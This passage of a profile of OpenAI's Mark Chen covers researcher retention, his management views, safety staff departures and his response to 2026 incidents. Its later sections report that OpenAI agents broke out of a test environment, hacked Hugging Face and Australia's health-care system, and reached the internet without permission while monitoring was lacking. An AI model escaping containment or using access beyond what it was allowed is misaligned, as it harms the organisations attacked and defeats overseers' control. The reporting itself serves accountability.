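Competition alone could explain nearly everything Chen has done to keep researchers. Roytburg cites an industry estimate that fewer than 1,000 people in the world can advance the most capable language models on their own. With so few, any laboratory would court them personally, raise their pay, and decide which of them it most needed to keep. Zuckerberg was apparently delivering soup to researchers before Chen was, even though Meta had no board crisis.

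The experience of the crisis would also have been little help in dealing with Meta. In 2023 the staff could stay together even if they left OpenAI, because Microsoft had offered jobs to all of them. Meta made separate offers to the people it wanted, so solidarity was less useful and Chen had to persuade researchers one at a time.

Chen traces some of his ideas about managing people to two experiences that began outside OpenAI and are unrelated to the firing. He helps coach the US team for the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students. He told Core Memory that contestants and researchers both have good and bad spells and mustn't let a string of failures shake their confidence, and that much of the job is "morale management". He also said he had disliked how people in trading hid their discoveries and did not trust even their own colleagues.

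The crisis may still have made him quicker to worry. He had seen almost an entire company prepare to leave within three days, and after that a manager could easily read a handful of resignations as the start of something larger. The burglary message would fit that fear, but it would fit anger at losing four colleagues to a rival just as well. Knowing how Chen handled outside offers before November 2023, when he led a smaller group, would help separate the two explanations, but he has not described this in these interviews.

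### Safety on his watch

In July 2025 MIT Technology Review asked Chen, as OpenAI's head of research, and Pachocki about the safety researchers who had left after the superalignment team ended. Chen called such departures personal decisions and said the field sometimes develops in a way that no longer suits a person's research. Both men said alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend, was now part of the core business and no longer the concern of one team. Their response does little to address Leike's complaint, which was partly about computing power. Chen now helps allocate that computing power.

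He faced harder questions a year later. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Forlini (2026) reported in *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* that Toner, the former director, was among those who wanted OpenAI to "share far more details". Other break-ins came to light over the next two months, including one into Australia's national health-care system that OpenAI had taken 84 days to report to the government.

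In a September interview with MIT Technology Review, summarised in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), Chen said that the hacks were accidents during the testing of experimental models and that they had happened on his watch. He attributed the known cases to one cluster of activity in May and June, involving the same few models and a flawed testing procedure that OpenAI had since dropped. But that procedure was not the whole problem, because on the day of the interview OpenAI published a report on another incident, in which agents had reached the public internet without permission after the company had taken preventive measures.

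It is also harder to call the incident an "accident" if OpenAI's leaders knew of the danger. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) quotes a New York Times report that two employees had emailed executives months earlier to say that nobody was monitoring new models properly during testing. The executives answered that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that OpenAI could release the models on time. Newsroom America names Brockman as one of the executives. Neither account indicates whether Chen saw the warnings.

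Chen said that OpenAI now monitored every training run and had moved 5% to 10% of its computing power from training to safety work. In 2023, OpenAI had promised the superalignment team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. The newer share could easily be more computing power in total, since OpenAI has far more than it did in 2023, but that share also has to cover monitoring.

OpenAI had paused the training of its latest models a few days before the interview, but Chen said the company would not choose to fall far behind the frontier. Pachocki had called for stronger safeguards and international coordination earlier that month. That call is compatible with Chen's position, because a company can want everyone to slow down and still refuse to slow down alone.

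Chen also argued that OpenAI's survival was important because the company cared deeply about alignment. This view conflicts with Toner's 2023 remark about destroying the company. Chen may not have learned the argument from the crisis, since Anthropic's leaders have long made much the same case for their own company.
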